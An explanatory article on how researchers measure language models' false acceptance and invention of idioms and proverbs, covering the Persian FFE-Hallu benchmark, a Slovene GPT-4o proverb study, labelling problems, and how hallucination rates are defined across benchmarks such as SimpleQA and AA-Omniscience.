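# Hallucinated idioms and proverbs in large language models: how false acceptance and overgeneration are measured

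## What it means to hallucinate an idiom

Large language models sometimes treat a made-up saying as an established one. A well-known case from April 2025 involves AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports that users could type a nonsense phrase followed by the word "meaning" and get a confident definition. One overview explained the made-up saying "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time.

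The reading itself is reasonable. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* called it a logical attempt and attributed the failure to the assumption that the question was about an established phrase. Someone who met the sentence in a novel might read it the same way. The error is the claim, stated or implied, that English speakers already use these words with this meaning. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, the general term for output that a language model makes up and presents as if it had a basis. A model can also invent the phrase itself, as when a user asks for a real proverb on some theme and the model returns one that nobody uses.

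### Idioms, proverbs and fixed wording

An idiom is a phrase whose conventional meaning differs from its literal one, such as "kick the bucket", which means to die. A proverb is a whole sentence that gives advice or makes a common observation, such as "Actions speak louder than words". *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) groups the two as fixed figurative expressions, which have a conventional wording and a meaning that is largely not the sum of their words. The paper also introduced a Persian benchmark (a standard set of test items) that supplies much of the evidence on this subject.

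Linguists call a meaning compositional when a listener can work it out from the words and the grammar, as with "kick the ball". The idiom "kick the bucket" is not compositional because it means "die", which has nothing to do with kicking or buckets, so a learner of English has to memorise the whole phrase.

Because an idiom's wording is fixed, its words can't be replaced with near-synonyms. *Idioms* (Sailer, 2024) gives the standard examples: "kick the pail" and "punt the bucket" do not mean "to die", unlike "kick the bucket". The grammar is more flexible. The verb can change tense, but the passive ("The bucket was kicked by Alex") normally has only the literal meaning. Sailer quotes an exception from real use: "you never know when the bucket will be kicked".

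Both properties come in degrees. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, argued that linguists were wrong to identify idioms with non-compositional meaning, because this left out convention, among other things. "Pull strings" is an idiom even though each part carries some of the meaning, with "pull" standing for using and "strings" for connections. Wording can also vary. Sailer notes that "break the ice" keeps its idiomatic meaning when changed to "shatter the ice". The German equivalent of "sell like hotcakes" refers to warm rolls, and speakers can use different regional words for the rolls.

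An invented saying lacks convention, though it may have a good rhythm and an obvious moral. People can often work out a proverb from its image the first time they hear it. A language model can do the same with a fake, so being able to interpret a saying doesn't show whether anyone uses it. For that, the model needs some trace of real usage from its training, down to the exact words. Hosseini and colleagues cite a line from the classical Persian poet Saadi, "The teacher's strictness is better than the father's love". One model replaced "strictness" with "beating", which turned a proverb that Persian speakers know into one that does not exist.

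### Two standards of hallucination

A researcher who calls an output a hallucination has to say what it should have agreed with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a general hallucination benchmark, allows either the model's input or its training text as the reference.

An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and nothing in the input supports or refutes it. For example, a model might describe the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

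Bang and colleagues distinguish both kinds of hallucination from factuality, which means correctness about the world. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data.

FFE-Hallu uses a different reference point, the language as people use it. Hosseini and colleagues also classify the errors they study as extrinsic hallucination, but they follow earlier surveys in using the term for information that known facts do not support. They ask whether each expression exists in Persian, regardless of what was in the model's training data.

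The standards give different results for an invented proverb that has entered the training data, which is a plausible case. In *Hallucinated proverbs*, the linguist Zwicky (2025) discusses "a loose dog won't surf", which WIRED magazine had printed on 23 April 2025 as an example of a fake that AI Overviews would explain. When Zwicky searched for the phrase within a few days of the article, the overview cited the article as a source and described the phrase as a playful idiom, invented by AI Overviews, for something that is unlikely to happen.

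Suppose a later web page lists the phrase as a genuine American saying, a developer trains a model on that page, and the model then tells a user the saying is real. The model has made a factual error, but HalluLens does not count it as a hallucination, because its rule exempts any output that some part of the training data supports. Under FFE-Hallu's standard, the answer is a hallucination and will remain one unless people start using the phrase.

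The WIRED article alone would be a less clear case, because it contains both the supposed definition and a statement that the phrase is made up. Bang and colleagues note that contradictory training data can lead a model to produce output that agrees with no particular part of the data, and they also count such output as a hallucination.

Real sayings can produce the reverse disagreement. Zwicky also describes a comic strip in which a character makes up the idiom "had the radish" to see whether it will catch on. Wolfgang Mieder, a scholar of proverbs, recognised it, because some speakers in Vermont say it of something that is spent or done for. If a model trained without any example of the Vermont usage produced the phrase by chance, it would have hallucinated in the HalluLens sense, even though the expression is attested. The example also shows a weakness in FFE-Hallu's question, since "exists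 in the language" doesn't specify how many speakers must use an expression.

FFE-Hallu's standard is the right one for someone who wants to put a Persian proverb in a letter, because the writer cares whether Persian speakers say it, not whether the model saw it in training. The HalluLens distinction is more useful to a developer because the remedies differ. A model that invents a proverb to fill a gap in its knowledge should learn to abstain, whereas a model that learned a fake one from an unreliable page needs better information.

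The HalluLens standard is hard for outside researchers to apply, though, because they can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data. In one of their tests, Bang and colleagues get around this by asking about animals, plants and products they invented, reasoning that no training data can contain knowledge of them. The same is true of a newly invented saying, so the two standards agree in that case, and this test inspired Hosseini and colleagues' own test of fake idioms. The agreement may not last, because FFE-Hallu is a fixed list that anyone can download, and its sayings could end up in training data. HalluLens guards against this by generating new questions for each evaluation.

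### Endorsing and producing

Hosseini and colleagues define figurative hallucination as generating or endorsing a fixed figurative expression that sounds idiomatic and plausible but does not exist. Generating such expressions and endorsing them need different tests.

In endorsement, the user supplies an invented expression and the model treats it as real. The badger answer is a clear case because the sentence Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* quotes from the overview begins by calling the phrase an idiom. If a model offered the same reading as a guess about an unfamiliar phrase, that would not be endorsement. Each endorsement of an invented expression is a false acceptance, and a model's false acceptance rate is the share of invented expressions it treats as real.

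In production tasks, the user gives a meaning, or a saying in another language, and the model must supply the matching expression. The model overgenerates when it answers with an expression nobody uses. If it answers with a real proverb that means something else, Hosseini and colleagues count the answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination.

When researchers test endorsement, they choose the fake sayings in advance, so they know the right verdict for each and a program can count the errors. When a model has to produce a proverb, it may return anything, so a person who knows the language has to judge each answer.

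The two behaviours also seem to draw on different abilities. Hosseini and colleagues found that competence in one did not guarantee competence in the other. One model they tested rejected fakes fairly well but invented almost everything it offered as a translation. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models and translation systems on Moroccan Arabic and found that producing a good translation of a figurative expression and picking the right one out of two were separate skills. Their test concerned what expressions mean, not whether they exist, so it offers only indirect support. Still, a single hallucination rate that combined endorsing fakes with producing them would be hard to interpret.

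### Hallucination or creativity

People invent sayings all the time, and every proverb was new once. So why call it a hallucination when a model does it?

Hosseini and colleagues give two reasons. First, their benchmark is meant to test knowledge of authentic expressions, not to reward invention. This reason only justifies how the test is scored. Second, users may mistake an invented expression for part of the culture. They cite the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more inclined to believe statements that sound familiar. A fake proverb built on a familiar pattern sounds familiar the first time someone reads it. Learners and non-native speakers are the most exposed because they cannot rely on a native speaker's sense of the language to check it.

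This argument is convincing when the user has asked for an existing saying. The production test requires a "culturally valid" Persian idiom or proverb, so a model that makes one up gives the user something they did not want, without warning. The model must also output only the expression, so if it follows the instructions, it cannot say that it has none to offer or mark a suggestion as its own. The test therefore measures how often models invent expressions when they have to answer, not how often they would present an invention as real if they were free to add a remark.

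The argument fails when the user has asked for something new. A novelist who wants proverbs for an imaginary kingdom needs sayings that do not exist, so a real one is a bad answer. Bang and colleagues make the same allowance for fiction. Many everyday requests fall in between. A user who asks for "a saying about patience" probably wants a real one, but a new one would do little harm if the model said it was new. Whether an invented saying is a hallucination thus depends on the request and on how the model presents its answer.

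### The design of FFE-Hallu

The benchmark tests Persian with 600 items, 200 in each of three tasks. In the first, the model reads the meaning of an idiom or proverb and must produce an expression that fits. In the second, the model must say whether invented expressions made to resemble Persian ones are genuine. Hosseini and colleagues ask about each expression twice, once whether it is real and once whether it is fake. In the third, the model must find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom or proverb that has at least one verified Persian counterpart. The second task measures endorsement, and the other two measure production.

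Hosseini and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemma3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They chose models that were strong in general so that failures would point to a weakness with figurative language specifically. They tested only Persian, which they describe as an underrepresented language, because their annotators were native speakers. Error rates could be quite different in English, where models have far more text to learn from.

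All six models date from 2024 and 2025. No FFE-Hallu results for models released in 2026 appear to be public, and in October 2026 R'baiti and colleagues still described the benchmark by the original results for these six. We therefore don't know how often the best current models invent Persian proverbs or accept invented ones.

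## How researchers decide that an expression does not exist

When a model accepts as real an expression that is listed as fake, researchers count an error, which is correct only if nobody uses the expression. Production tasks have the same problem, because someone has to decide whether a proverb the model supplied exists. The Italian benchmark ProverbIT, which uses real proverbs with invented endings, also depends on nobody using those endings.

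Researchers can't directly observe that an expression doesn't exist, so they search for it where a real one ought to appear. If they don't find it, they conclude that it doesn't exist. The reliability of that conclusion depends on where they searched.

### Where researchers look

Researchers can start with dictionaries, but these leave out some sayings in common use and keep others that have faded. Meterc and Mrvič describe both problems in Slovene in *The Best Known and Frequently Used Slovene Proverbs According to ChatGPT-4o*. The standard dictionary of Slovene contains about 600 proverbs and similar expressions. Earlier research found that 73.6% of them were known to more than half of the people surveyed, which leaves about a quarter that at least half did not know. The dictionary also lacks "The day is known by the morning", which occurs about 800 times in a large collection of modern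 Slovene text.

Native speakers know sayings that no dictionary has recorded, and they often notice at once when a word is wrong, but no speaker knows every saying. Zolfaghari searched 100,000 Persian proverbs in *تیپ‌ها و شخصیت‌های فولکلوریک و کمیک در ضرب‌المثل‌های ایرانی*, an article on folk and comic characters in Iranian proverbs. Even if many of those are variants or out of use, one or two annotators could not know them all. Zwicky points out that some expressions are used only by small groups, even single families, and that dictionaries seldom mark these restrictions. Most Americans would presumably call "had the radish" made up, but speakers in Vermont know it.

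A corpus, a large searchable collection of text, does not depend on anyone's memory, but proverbs are rare in writing, so a corpus can lack real ones. Meterc and Mrvič used metaFida, a Slovene corpus of about 6 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). 99% of speakers know the Slovene version of "Don't put off until tomorrow what you can do today", but it occurs only about 90 times in metaFida, or once in every 67 million tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million tokens would contain it once or twice on average, and could easily contain none. For a saying that one speaker in twenty knows, finding no examples even in 6 billion tokens would be weak evidence that it does not exist.

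A survey directly measures how many people know a saying. The Slovene survey that Meterc and Mrvič relied on covered 527 speakers. But respondents can only rate the sayings on the questionnaire, which can't include thousands of expressions. For example, the survey has no figures for the Slovene versions of "Nothing new under the sun" and "An apple a day drives the doctor away", although both are fairly common in the corpus. People may also report knowing a saying because it resembles ones they do know, and the same kind of resemblance makes a good fake persuasive.

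Web search covers far more text than any of these, but researchers have much less control over what counts as a hit. A phrase may turn up because someone mistranslated it, made a joke of it or included it in an article about fake sayings. These problems affect automatic labelling too, since Hosseini and colleagues let their model judges search the web when checking whether expressions existed.

### The four kinds of fake in FFE-Hallu

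FFE-Hallu's 200 invented expressions are of four kinds, which need different evidence. Native speakers made two of the kinds by hand, starting from real expressions:

- Word perturbation replaces one important word with another that is related in meaning or similar in sound. "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" is a real Persian proverb, and the fake is "The sun won't stay behind the clouds".
- Semantic inversion keeps the structure and reverses the meaning. "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" becomes "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".

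OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the other two kinds, which do not start from any real expression:

- Structural mimicry copies the build of Persian proverbs, such as parallel halves, a contrast, or a cause followed by its effect, without borrowing words from an existing one.
- Cultural or historical fabrication takes things that are common in Persian proverbs, such as rituals, occupations and historical figures, and puts them in an event or story that is entirely made up.

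Hosseini and colleagues took the patterns for these drafts from a linguistic study of Persian proverbs that Zolfaghari co-wrote. Their paper gives worked examples only for the kinds made by hand.

They based the categories on mistakes that models had made in the production task, such as the altered line from Saadi about the teacher. The handmade fakes test whether a model detects a small change to an expression it may have learned. GPT-4o's fakes test whether rhythm or a familiar cultural reference is enough to make a model accept an expression as real. Models generally did better on word perturbation and cultural fabrication than on the other two categories.

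Two native speakers who are experts in figurative language reviewed all the fakes and confirmed that none appeared in dictionaries or in natural use. They also checked that GPT-4o's drafts resembled real Persian sayings, and refined them. A third annotator helped settle disagreements. This procedure is sensible, and Hosseini and colleagues argue that only native speakers with a strong cultural background could have told the subtler fakes from real expressions. However, they don't say which dictionaries the annotators consulted, how they looked for natural use, or how often they disagreed about a fake. The paper's agreement figures cover only the labelling of model outputs.

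The likely mistakes depend on the kind of expression. An altered proverb may be a genuine variant used somewhere the annotators have never lived. A GPT-4o draft may be an obscure real saying that the model reproduced instead of inventing one, and that neither reviewer recognised.

Semantic inversion can also make it harder to check by web search that an expression does not exist. In Persian, the fake about the foolish friend has the same words as the real proverb in a different order. A search engine that ignores word order will return pages with the original, and a careless reader or a model judge could mistake them for evidence that the fake is real.

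### The sun and the moon

The fake in the word-perturbation example is close to something people may really say. SubLearn's *آفتاب همیشه پشت ابر نمی‌ماند*, a page for learners of Persian, presents "The sun doesn't always stay behind clouds" as a proverb and lists the moon version as a synonym.

The proverb in SubLearn is worded slightly differently from the fake in FFE-Hallu. It includes "always", which the fake lacks, and its word for the sun is *aftab* rather than *khorshid*. According to SubLearn, "always" is a key part of the proverb and *aftab* is the standard word in it.

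This is weak evidence even for the *aftab* version. The page has no named author, date or source. It also explains the proverb inconsistently, first as meaning that hard times will end, then, in a sample dialogue, as meaning that the truth will come out. The page could be repeating a mistake, perhaps one that a language model made. It also doesn't support the exact words that Hosseini and colleagues labelled fake, so it isn't a reason to call the item mislabelled.

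If Persian speakers do use the *aftab* version, the item is harder to interpret, because the supposed fake differs from a real proverb about the sun by only one near-synonym and one missing adverb. A model that has learned the real proverb might accept the fake as a variant of it. That would still be an error under the rule that fixed expressions have fixed words, which also excludes "kick the pail". But it would be a much smaller error than accepting a saying with no basis, and a yes-or-no test scores the two the same. Searching a large Persian corpus for the proverb with each word for the sun, with and without "always", would be a better check than SubLearn.

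### What wrong labels do to a score

If 10 of the 200 fakes were actually real, a model with perfect knowledge of Persian would accept those 10 and reject the other 190. Its false acceptance rate would then be 5% when it should be zero.

In general, if *m* is the share of supposed fakes that are real, *f* is the rate at which a model accepts true fakes, and *r* is the rate at which it accepts the mislabelled real ones, then:

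measured rate = (1 − *m*) × *f* + *m* × *r*

If 5% of the items labelled as fake are real expressions, a model that accepts 20% of the actual fakes and 90% of the real expressions would score 23.5%. A model that accepts most fakes would barely be affected, because it would have accepted the mislabelled items anyway. Mislabelling matters most for the best models. Under one of the two questions in FFE-Hallu, the lowest rate that Hosseini and colleagues report is 2.5%, or five items out of 200, which a handful of bad labels could account for.

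Wrong labels can also change the ranking. Rare sayings are the most likely to be mislabeled as fake, because two annotators may both fail to recognize them. A model that wasn't trained on these sayings will probably reject them too and get credit for it. In the example above, a model that rejected everything would score 0% and rank above the model that recognized every Persian proverb. So the better models get at Persian, the more these mistakes could count against them. One remedy would be to have a larger and more varied group of speakers check the supposed fakes that several strong models classify as real.

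### Degrees of existence in Slovene

FFE-Hallu labels each test expression real or fake. Meterc and Mrvič had more evidence for each expression, and their results fit less clearly into those two categories.

In June 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o four prompts, each asking for 20 Slovene proverbs: the most common and widespread, the best known among speakers, the most common in written texts, and the most popular. They checked the answers against metaFida, the survey and a modern proverb dictionary. To distinguish sayings that have gone out of use from those with no recorded history, they also checked Pregovori, a collection of more than 37,000 proverbs and similar expressions from over 2,500 sources, dating from 1578 to 2010.

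Most of the answers were good. In each list, 15 to 18 expressions were among the most widely known proverbs in the survey, or 17 to 19 when counting proverbs that the survey had not covered but that were frequent in metaFida. One answer, "Don't bet on one card", was a real idiom put in the imperative, not a proverb.

Three expressions had no support in either text collection, even as variants. One of them appeared in two lists, so together they filled 4 of the 80 places, or 5%.

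The 5% figure describes short lists of famous proverbs from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old, and would be a poor estimate of how often models invent sayings in general. The lists repeat one another so much that their 80 places hold only about 40 different expressions. The date of the query mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Lists from the same day largely matched, and all three unsupported expressions came from 17 June, none from 5 June. The task was also easy, since the best-known proverbs are probably the ones that appear most often in a model's training data. When Meterc and Mrvič asked for lists of up to 300 proverbs, they got considerably more repetitions and hallucinations.

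The more lasting result is the range of cases between a standard proverb and an invention.

| Degree | GPT-4o's answer, in English | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | "Strike the iron, while it is hot" | 98.5% of speakers know it; about 250 occurrences in metaFida |
| Attested variant | "Where there's smoke, there is also fire" | Adds one adverb to the dictionary's main form; the dictionary lists 15 variants |
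| Unattested variant | "Speech is silver, silence is gold" | The closest form in modern use has a different Slovene noun for "silence" |
| Recast proverb | In paraphrase: one friend's help in hard times outweighs a thousand friends in good times | The usual form is "You recognize a friend in misfortune" |
| Blend | "He who works hard, gets far" | Takes its ending from "Slowly, one gets far"; ungrammatical in Slovene |
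| No known source | "Don't be afraid of early rising, be afraid of going to bed late" | Nothing similar in metaFida or Pregovori |

Meterc and Mrvič think the English proverb probably influenced the answer about silence. They call the one about friends a partial hallucination, because GPT-4o seems to have rewritten a real proverb on the pattern "one X is worth a thousand Y". The remaining unsupported expression, "Work makes a man out of a man", is also a blend that borrows from "Clothes make the man". The saying about early rising is harder to judge, because it has no obvious source among Slovene proverbs and the only evidence against it is its absence from the two collections.

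GPT-4o's answer about silence is the hardest to classify as either real or fake. The model replaced a noun with a near-synonym, as FFE-Hallu's annotators did deliberately to make word-perturbation fakes. Meterc and Mrvič, however, matched the answer to a real proverb and treated the change as a problem of form. The two teams could therefore give opposite labels to the same kind of output.

The result depends heavily on the rule. Under the lenient rule, an expression fails only if it has no relative in either collection, and 5% of the places fail. A strict rule would accept only forms that the proverb dictionary also lists. Meterc and Mrvič found 14 to 16 such forms in each list, so 20% to 30% of each list would fail. The lenient rule is enough for a language learner who wants to be understood, but someone printing a proverb on a wedding invitation needs the strict one. A researcher who reports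 a hallucination rate should say which rule the annotators followed.

Asking GPT-4o did not help establish which proverbs exist. Meterc and Mrvič asked it for 20 proverbs from the modern proverb dictionary, and its list included a made-up one about water running to its own mill. When they asked for proverbs not yet in the dictionary, it listed some that were already there, including "Where there is a will, there is a way".

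### Fakes that stop being fake

A correct judgment that an expression does not exist can go out of date. "You can't lick a badger twice" had presumably never been a saying when someone typed it into Google, but by 23 April 2025 it was in a WIRED headline, which Zwicky quotes. A researcher who only counts occurrences in a corpus that includes news from that spring will find the phrase attested. Most of those occurrences will come from people discussing the phrase as a fake, so someone has to read them to see whether anyone uses it as a saying about tricking people twice.

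Publicity also makes the badger saying a less useful test. A model trained on those articles can reject the saying based on the coverage, which reveals little about how the model would treat a fake that was not in its training data.

FFE-Hallu's items face the same risk now that the list is public. The paper labels the sun proverb "fake", but anyone who posts a copy of the list without its labels will put 200 plausible, invented Persian sayings on the web. If speakers then start using one, its "fake" label will be wrong. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should first repeat the search for real use and report the date of that search with the scores.

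## Correct, incorrect and hallucinated answers

FFE-Hallu's annotators label each expression a model supplies as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. An answer is hallucinated if the expression does not exist as a Persian idiom or proverb. If the expression does exist, the answer is correct when its conventional meaning matches the meaning in the request, and incorrect otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues instruct model judges, which are language models that label other models' answers, to follow the same order. The judges search for the expression, find its figurative meaning, and then compare that meaning with the reference.

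Annotators need to check whether an expression is in use before they judge its meaning, because an expression that nobody uses has no conventional meaning to compare. If they started with meaning, they could only judge what the words suggest, and a made-up proverb will often pass because the model composed it to fit the request. GPT-4o's recast Slovene proverb, in which one friend's help in hard times outweighs a thousand friends in good times, would pass as a good answer to a request for a saying about true friendship if nobody checked whether Slovenes say it.

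A score that counts only right and wrong answers does not distinguish misremembering a saying from making one up. Given human-written definitions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 50% right and DeepSeek-R1 48.5%, but 15% of Claude's answers were hallucinated, compared with 27% of DeepSeek-R1's. Hallucinated answers are also harder for users to check. A user can look up a real proverb and find that it means something else, but failing to find a proverb is only weak evidence that it was invented, because dictionaries also leave out real sayings.

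### Two Persian answers

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate each failure with an answer from the production task. In one example, the definition was regretting a wrong action and firmly deciding not to repeat it, and the expected idiom was "to burn the back of one's hand". The model answered "to break a vow", which is a real Persian expression but implies that the person does repeat the mistake, so the answer is incorrect.

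In the other example, the definition was someone who considers themselves superior to others, and the expected idiom was "a special thread spun separately". The model answered "a mouse in a haystack". No such Persian idiom exists, so the answer is classed as hallucinated regardless of its meaning. The phrase resembles the English "a needle in a haystack", which describes something hard to find and is unrelated to conceit.

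Any real expression with the right meaning counts as correct, even if it isn't the expected idiom. This is fair to a model that gives a different saying for the same idea, but it means a program can't grade answers by matching them word for word against the reference.

### Hard cases

"A mouse in a haystack" is easy to classify because it is neither real nor apt. The altered line from Saadi, "The teacher's beating is better than the father's love", is harder because it roughly fits a request for a saying about the value of strict teaching, and all but one of its main words are right. Hosseini and colleagues still treat it as a hallucination, and say the new word distorts the line's moral and makes it less culturally acceptable. The label follows from the rule that fixed expressions have fixed words, but it puts a mostly correct classical proverb in the same category as an invented phrase.

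The scheme fits plain literal phrases less well. Suppose a model answers the definition about superiority with "a conceited person". In the production task, this counts as a hallucination because the category covers literal phrases as well as fabrications, even though nobody would mistake the phrase for a proverb. The instructions to the model judges, however, put merely literal expressions under "incorrect".

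It can also be hard to tell a literal phrase from an idiom. The paper's example of a real but incorrect answer is "to break a vow", which, judging by its English translation, describes the act almost directly. A stricter annotator might decide that it is just a phrase and count it as a hallucination.

In the translation task, Hosseini and colleagues also count word-for-word translations as hallucinations, for two reasons. They tell the model to give an equivalent figurative expression, not a literal translation, and a fluent literal translation could mislead non-native speakers because it introduces an expression that doesn't exist in Persian. For example, if a model translated "kick the bucket" word for word into Persian, a learner could mistake the result for a Persian idiom and repeat it.

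A literal phrase is arguably not a hallucination if it isn't presented as a saying. Translators often replace an idiom with its plain meaning without making anything up. In FFE-Hallu, though, users who ask for a Persian idiom and get back a phrase with no comment will assume it is one. This is a good reason to count a literal translation of "kick the bucket" as a hallucination, since it looks like an idiom. The case is much weaker for a plain "to die", which fails to do what the user asked but invents nothing. A separate label for plain paraphrases would keep them out of the hallucination rate.

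A word-for-word translation can also be correct, because some proverbs use the same image in several languages. The Slovene "Strike the iron, while it is hot" is nearly identical to the English version, so a model that translated the English literally could produce a real Slovene proverb. Annotators still need to check whether the proverb exists, however the model produced it.

Annotators may not be able to apply the scheme to rare regional sayings, even though it is clear how these should be labelled. "Had the radish" is a correct answer to a request for an English idiom meaning "worn out", but annotators who don't recognise it will label it hallucinated. Because they will agree with each other, the mistake won't show up as a disagreement. A label for unresolved cases would let researchers report a range instead of having to decide each case.

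An answer's meaning can also match the request only partly. Suppose a user wants an English proverb that says people who start early have an advantage. "The early bird catches the worm" fits. "Make hay while the sun shines" is about acting while conditions are good, which only overlaps with the request. For translations, Hosseini and colleagues require the meaning to match accurately and tell the model judges that it must be "exactly aligned". By that standard the hay proverb is incorrect, the same label as "to break a vow", which means the opposite of what the user in that example wanted.

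### No label for declining

None of the three labels covers a model that declines to answer. The production task allows only an expression as output, and in the translation task Hosseini and colleagues ask the model to end with a final choice. A model that replied "I don't know one" would be disobeying its instructions. Under a strict reading, the reply would also count as a hallucination because it is a literal phrase, not a saying.

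Benchmarks for factual questions distinguish admitting ignorance from guessing. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. It labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

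The tested models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unattempted and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unattempted and got 36.1% wrong. A test that makes every model answer would miss this difference in how often they decline.

SimpleQA's "incorrect" label is broader than FFE-Hallu's because it covers both wrong answers and invented ones. Van Dijk is a real footballer who didn't score, but a footballer who never existed would get the same label. Applied to proverbs, SimpleQA's scheme would also give the same label to "to break a vow" and "a mouse in a haystack", which FFE-Hallu separates. However, SimpleQA has a label for refusals, which FFE-Hallu lacks.

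*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The researchers label each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct answers are accurate but not at the right level of detail. The researchers tell the model that it may decline to answer and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

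Some answers are hard to label as attempted or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) examined automatic grading of SimpleQA-style answers and found that some recurring disagreements were over whether the model had attempted the question. Hedged answers are one cause of difficulty. Wei and colleagues mark an answer incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. Jackson and colleagues give their grader an example, labelled "not attempted", in which the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two people, one of them the right one.

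A Persian test that allowed models to decline would need a rule for replies that decline but still offer an invented expression. For example, a model might reply that it knows no established saying but could suggest "a mouse in a haystack". Calling this a hallucination would defeat the purpose of the measure, which is to detect invented expressions presented as real.

### What "hallucination rate" measures

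Hosseini and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated answers by the number of all answers. Jackson and colleagues divide by the number of answers that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, keeps the formula but drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

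The latest models vary widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. These rates measure how readily the models guess at specialist facts, not how often they make up proverbs.

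Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of every 100 questions wrong, although its rate was 50%. Its net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, was 48. Together, the two figures imply about 65 right answers, 17 wrong ones, and 17 that were partly correct or not attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and 4 or 5 wrong. Claude answered more questions correctly, but on the rest it was much more likely than Gemini to give a wrong answer instead of a partly correct one or none.

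An invented example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. A model is asked for a proverb 100 times and may decline. It gives 40 correct answers, 20 real proverbs with the wrong meaning and 10 proverbs that don't exist, and it declines 30 times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers, as Hosseini and colleagues define them | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Non-existent share of the proverbs offered | 10 / 70 | 14% |
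| Incorrect answers, as Wei and colleagues define them | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Incorrect share of attempted answers | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| Hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it | 30 / (30 + 0 + 30) | 50% |

The 10% and the 50% are both called hallucination rates, but Jackson and colleagues' 50% counts the 20 real proverbs given the wrong meaning as hallucinations and leaves the 40 correct answers out of the denominator. If a grader judged 5 of those 20 answers partly correct, the 50% would fall to 42% and the 10% would stay the same.

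*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate another way, as how often a model answers when it should have declined. In one of its tests, the model has no supporting evidence for any of the 100 questions, so every answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. If the same rule applied to the proverb requests, all 70 attempts would count as hallucinations and the rate would be 70%.

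SimpleQA's main score isn't a hallucination rate at all. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either share is low. With *c* correct answers, *N* questions and *A* attempts, this works out as:

F-score = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*)

In the example, the F-score is 80/170, or 47%. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, here about 24%, so the model can gain by offering a proverb that is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

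Rates that only count errors have the opposite weakness, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones doesn't fully solve this. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a model that declined everything would get no credit for accuracy.

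FFE-Hallu has the reverse problem because its instructions don't allow models to decline. If the model in the example had to answer the 30 requests it declined, it might guess some correctly, give real proverbs with the wrong meaning, or invent proverbs. Its hallucination rate could then be anywhere from 10% to 40%, with no change in its knowledge of proverbs.

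## Overgeneration when models are asked for a real saying

A model overgenerates when someone asks it for a real saying and it supplies one that doesn't exist. The term comes from linguistics, where a generative grammar is a set of rules meant to produce every grammatical sentence of a language and nothing else. A grammar that also produces ungrammatical sentences overgenerates. For example, a rule that forms every English past tense by adding "-ed" produces "walked" but also "goed".

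Researchers who study hallucination have borrowed the term "overgeneration" and changed its meaning. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, describe SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations and other "overgeneration mistakes" in English text. They count an output as overgeneration if it contains something that does not follow from a reference text. For example, "My tie is blue" is not overgeneration when the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky", because the reference implies it. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, extended the competition to 14 languages, including Persian, and had annotators highlight the parts of each answer that Wikipedia did not support.

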